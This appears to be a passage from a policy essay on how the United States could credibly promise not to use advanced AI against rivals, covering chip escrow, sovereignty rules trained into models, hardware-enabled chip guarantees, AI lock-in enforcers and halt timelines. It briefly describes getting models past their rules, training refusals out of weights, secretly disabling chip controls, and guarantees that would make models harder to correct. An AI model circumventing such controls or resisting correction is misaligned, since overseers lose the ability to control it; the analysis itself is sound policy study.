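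Their best candidate is computing power. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would never need to take them back, so there would be no date after which it could safely break its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones. It might also strike the host and the rival at the same time. That would be harder than attacking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage could perhaps manage it.

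### Rules inside the models

The United States could also try to make its AI refuse to take part. Developers already write specifications of how a model should behave and train it to follow them. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. Even a rule that officials could later delete would be some evidence of their present intentions, and a public procedure for changing it would make it easier to notice if they did.

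A stronger version, called a foreclosure guarantee, makes trampling impossible instead of only penalizing it. American AI would either lack the skills that trampling requires, such as designing new strategic weapons, or refuse to use them even under orders. If rivals were certain of this, they would no longer have reason to fear the power shift or a new president.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a guarantee. Users can often get models to do things the developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply train its refusals away. Rivals would therefore need proof that the Americans had not altered the model since the last inspection, and that no secret data centre was running a different model. A model that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that human engineers could turn into weapons. Blocking those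 discoveries too could mean giving up much of the useful research.

AI systems also help build their successors. To last, the guarantee would have to make each model refuse to work on a new one that lacked the same guarantee. Developers would then find it harder to correct a model that turned out to have dangerous goals. A promise meant to reassure China could therefore increase the risk that people lose control of AI.

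Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose models. Patell and Guest discuss Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", which could fire only after an enemy attacked. But the owner might feed the sensors false signs of an attack so that it could strike first, and the enemy might hide a real attack from them. A missile that switched itself off over a rival's territory would need to detect only its own location, which is simpler to check. But this restriction would reassure the rival only if it covered most of the American arsenal.

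They also describe automatic penalties, such as cutting power to military data centres after an American first strike. Their precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran deal, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This is not encouraging for a weaker state, because the snapback worked against Iran, but the United States had faced no automatic penalty for leaving the deal.

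### Guarantees built into chips

Some of these ideas would be more credible if the hardware enforced them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each carry a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could record what the chip had done and prove certain facts about it to outsiders without revealing the rest. It could also block forbidden work.

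They distinguish two promises that states might make with such chips. A balance of power guarantee keeps any one country from getting too far ahead. The chips could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, or governments could share their best models or hold a veto over each other's largest projects. A sovereignty guarantee lets one country pull ahead but stops it from threatening the others. The leading country might promise not to develop technology that could defeat the others' nuclear deterrents, or to deploy AI weapons only for defence.

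Limits on training are much easier to verify than a sovereignty guarantee, because a chip can count its own calculations. But algorithms improve, so a model of the same size becomes more capable each year, and a country with more chips can use them to speed up that improvement. To verify a sovereignty guarantee, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research effort to be sure that nobody was inventing a new missile defence. Aarne and Petrie think this may become possible if AI running on such chips does most of the research. They describe drones that can tell defence from attack as one of their most speculative ideas.

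The leading country would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it could keep its lead. Accepting one is risky for a country that is behind, because if some unforeseen weapon appeared ten years later, that country would be far weaker and less able to object. A Chinese leader who took this risk seriously would demand a balance of power guarantee now, while his armed forces and economy still gave him something to bargain with.

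Any such system also needs chips that both sides trust. Governments might design the security parts together, or each might supply a processor to check the other's. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of chips. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered chips. Governments would also have to keep track of older chips without the extra processor, because a secret project could use them.

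The technology was not ready in February 2026, when Patell and Guest cited an estimate that it might need "several years" of development. A version that only reported what chips were doing could be ready sooner than one that rival governments trusted to control their armies.

Using chips to enforce an agreement can also favour a cheat. A state that secretly learns to disable the shared rules on its chips can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted. If chips only report, and one side stops reporting, the other can resume its own work at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases, even though they look weaker. In their simple model, both sides keep an agreement if each values winning the race at about one and a half times the existing balance, the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning, and each sees at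 least a 10% risk that a race ends in catastrophe. The players in the model are states, and a ruler who fears for his own position might value victory much more highly.

### AI as an enforcer of promises

Advanced AI might also prevent later leaders from going back on a promise, a risk that has weakened almost every promise so far. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with human-level abilities could preserve goals and pursue them for millions of years or longer. Digital information can be copied without loss, so an institution run by AI could store its original instructions in many places and check its working systems against them. Ageing, retirement and elections would not change its leadership. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and let it defend itself, little could remove it.

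No later president could withdraw from a treaty enforced in this way, so it would solve the problem that defeated Biden's negotiators with Iran. The parties would have to build the enforcer together and give it real power before either had a decisive advantage. They would also have to know that it had the goals they agreed on. Current methods cannot establish this, and a mistake could be permanent.

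Binding commitments would work equally well for bad promises. Rendall and colleagues note that they could help with coercion as well as cooperation, since a state could bind itself to carry out a terrible threat. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. Even respect for sovereignty could do great harm if an enforcer took it to mean protecting every existing government. The people living under those governments could not appeal to a later parliament or successor.

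Giving an enforcer a narrow task and an expiry date would be safer. For example, a twenty-year ban on using AI to attack another state's nuclear forces would outlast several presidents but still let a later generation correct its mistakes. A ruler would get less from it than from a permanent guarantee, but few rulers need a guarantee that extends far beyond their own lifetimes.

### Whether a halted state could punish a breach

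Until such an enforcer exists, a state has to punish breaches itself. In Spaniel's model, a state that gives up weapons can protect its bargain by keeping the ability to restart its program. A state that halts AI work would keep its researchers, its existing models and perhaps its chips. But it might still restart too slowly, because the advantage could go to whoever develops advanced AI first, whereas a nuclear deterrent is useful even to a latecomer.

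Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement limiting the computing power used in training. He estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a site drawing a gigawatt would take twelve.

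Suppose the United States secretly breaks a halt and needs twelve months to gain a decisive advantage. China discovers the breach after three months, takes four to build a data centre, and needs seven more to reach the level the United States had reached when the halt began. Suppose also that this level is enough for China to defend itself. China would reach it after fourteen months, two months too late. If China had kept its data centres intact and could restart them in one month, it would reach that level after eleven months, with one month to spare.

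A halt is therefore more self-enforcing if members keep their data centres under inspection than if they dismantle them. But intact data centres also make cheating quicker. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues puts safety first by requiring a state that leaves to give up its large chip clusters. A Chinese leader who suspected that Washington would cheat would probably want to keep China's clusters.

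The ability to restart would also decline over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that a halt might have to last for decades. By then the chips would be obsolete and many of the researchers would have retired or changed fields. The paper's open research questions include how long a country would need to produce chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI, and what could make a promise of non-aggression credible.

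Finke assumes that members cannot shut down each other's AI, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends an initial term of five years and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began building a large data centre. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, but battleships take longer to build than data centres.

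Four months' notice would give the remaining members some time to restart, although in the example above China needed eight months after it discovered the breach, even with its data centres intact. A longer notice period would protect them better, but it would also delay a member that had good reason to leave. A government planning to cheat would not give notice. Under an agreement that ends after five years, each side would at least have to trust the other for only a short time, so the ruler would not have to rely on the character of an American president twenty years from now.

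### Revolts, coups and a ruler's own safety

All these devices are meant to protect states from foreign attack. But a ruler can fall while his state survives, so the next table shows what each device could do for the ruler himself.

| Device | Foreign help for a revolt | A revolt or coup without foreign help | Personal safety after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Some, if it names covert action | None | None |
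| Deposit in escrow | Some, if someone can prove who was behind the revolt | None, and it could make matters worse | Some, if the host country makes the deposit |
| Rules trained into models | Some, against AI-run influence campaigns | None | None |
| Guarantees built into chips | Some, if they cover civilian AI too | Possibly a great deal, if the army is automated | None |

Rules trained into AI models seem best suited to preventing the danger in *AI 2027*, where AI helps to bring down the Chinese Communist Party. But a general rule about sovereignty leaves much open to interpretation. The UN Security Council authorised force in Libya in March 2011, so a model trained to follow the UN Charter might have helped to plan the air strikes that turned the war against Qaddafi. A narrower rule against helping any government run a secret influence campaign abroad would be clearer. It should still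 let the model tell a dissident how to organise a protest. A ruler might consider her a greater threat than a foreign influence campaign, but an American company that refused to help her would be taking part in his repression.

A deposit in escrow works badly here because a revolt has many causes. If the United States lost its money only when someone proved American involvement, it would have a strong incentive to hide its part. If it lost the money whenever the ruler fell, it would have a financial interest in keeping him in power, whatever he did to his people. Paying the forfeited money to his country would be even worse for him, because the generals who overthrew him would collect it.

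Control of the army's hardware could protect a ruler far more directly. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI, whoever controls those systems in practice controls the country. They hope that guarantees built into chips could keep such an army under democratic, civilian control, but the same chips could keep it loyal to a dictator. A foreign government that supplied them would be giving him the means to rule permanently. He might still hesitate to accept them, because anyone with a hidden way into the chips could turn his army against him.

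None of this technology would keep a ruler safe in exile, where he depends on his host. Escrow might help a little. If Nigeria had placed a large sum with a third country and stood to lose it by surrendering Charles Taylor, it would have had a reason to resist pressure to give him up. The deposit would have to outweigh only ordinary diplomatic pressure, not the prospect of world domination. But it would also give a government a financial reason to keep a man accused of war crimes out of court. And it would not protect a former ruler who travelled, as Pinochet did, to a country that had made no deposit.
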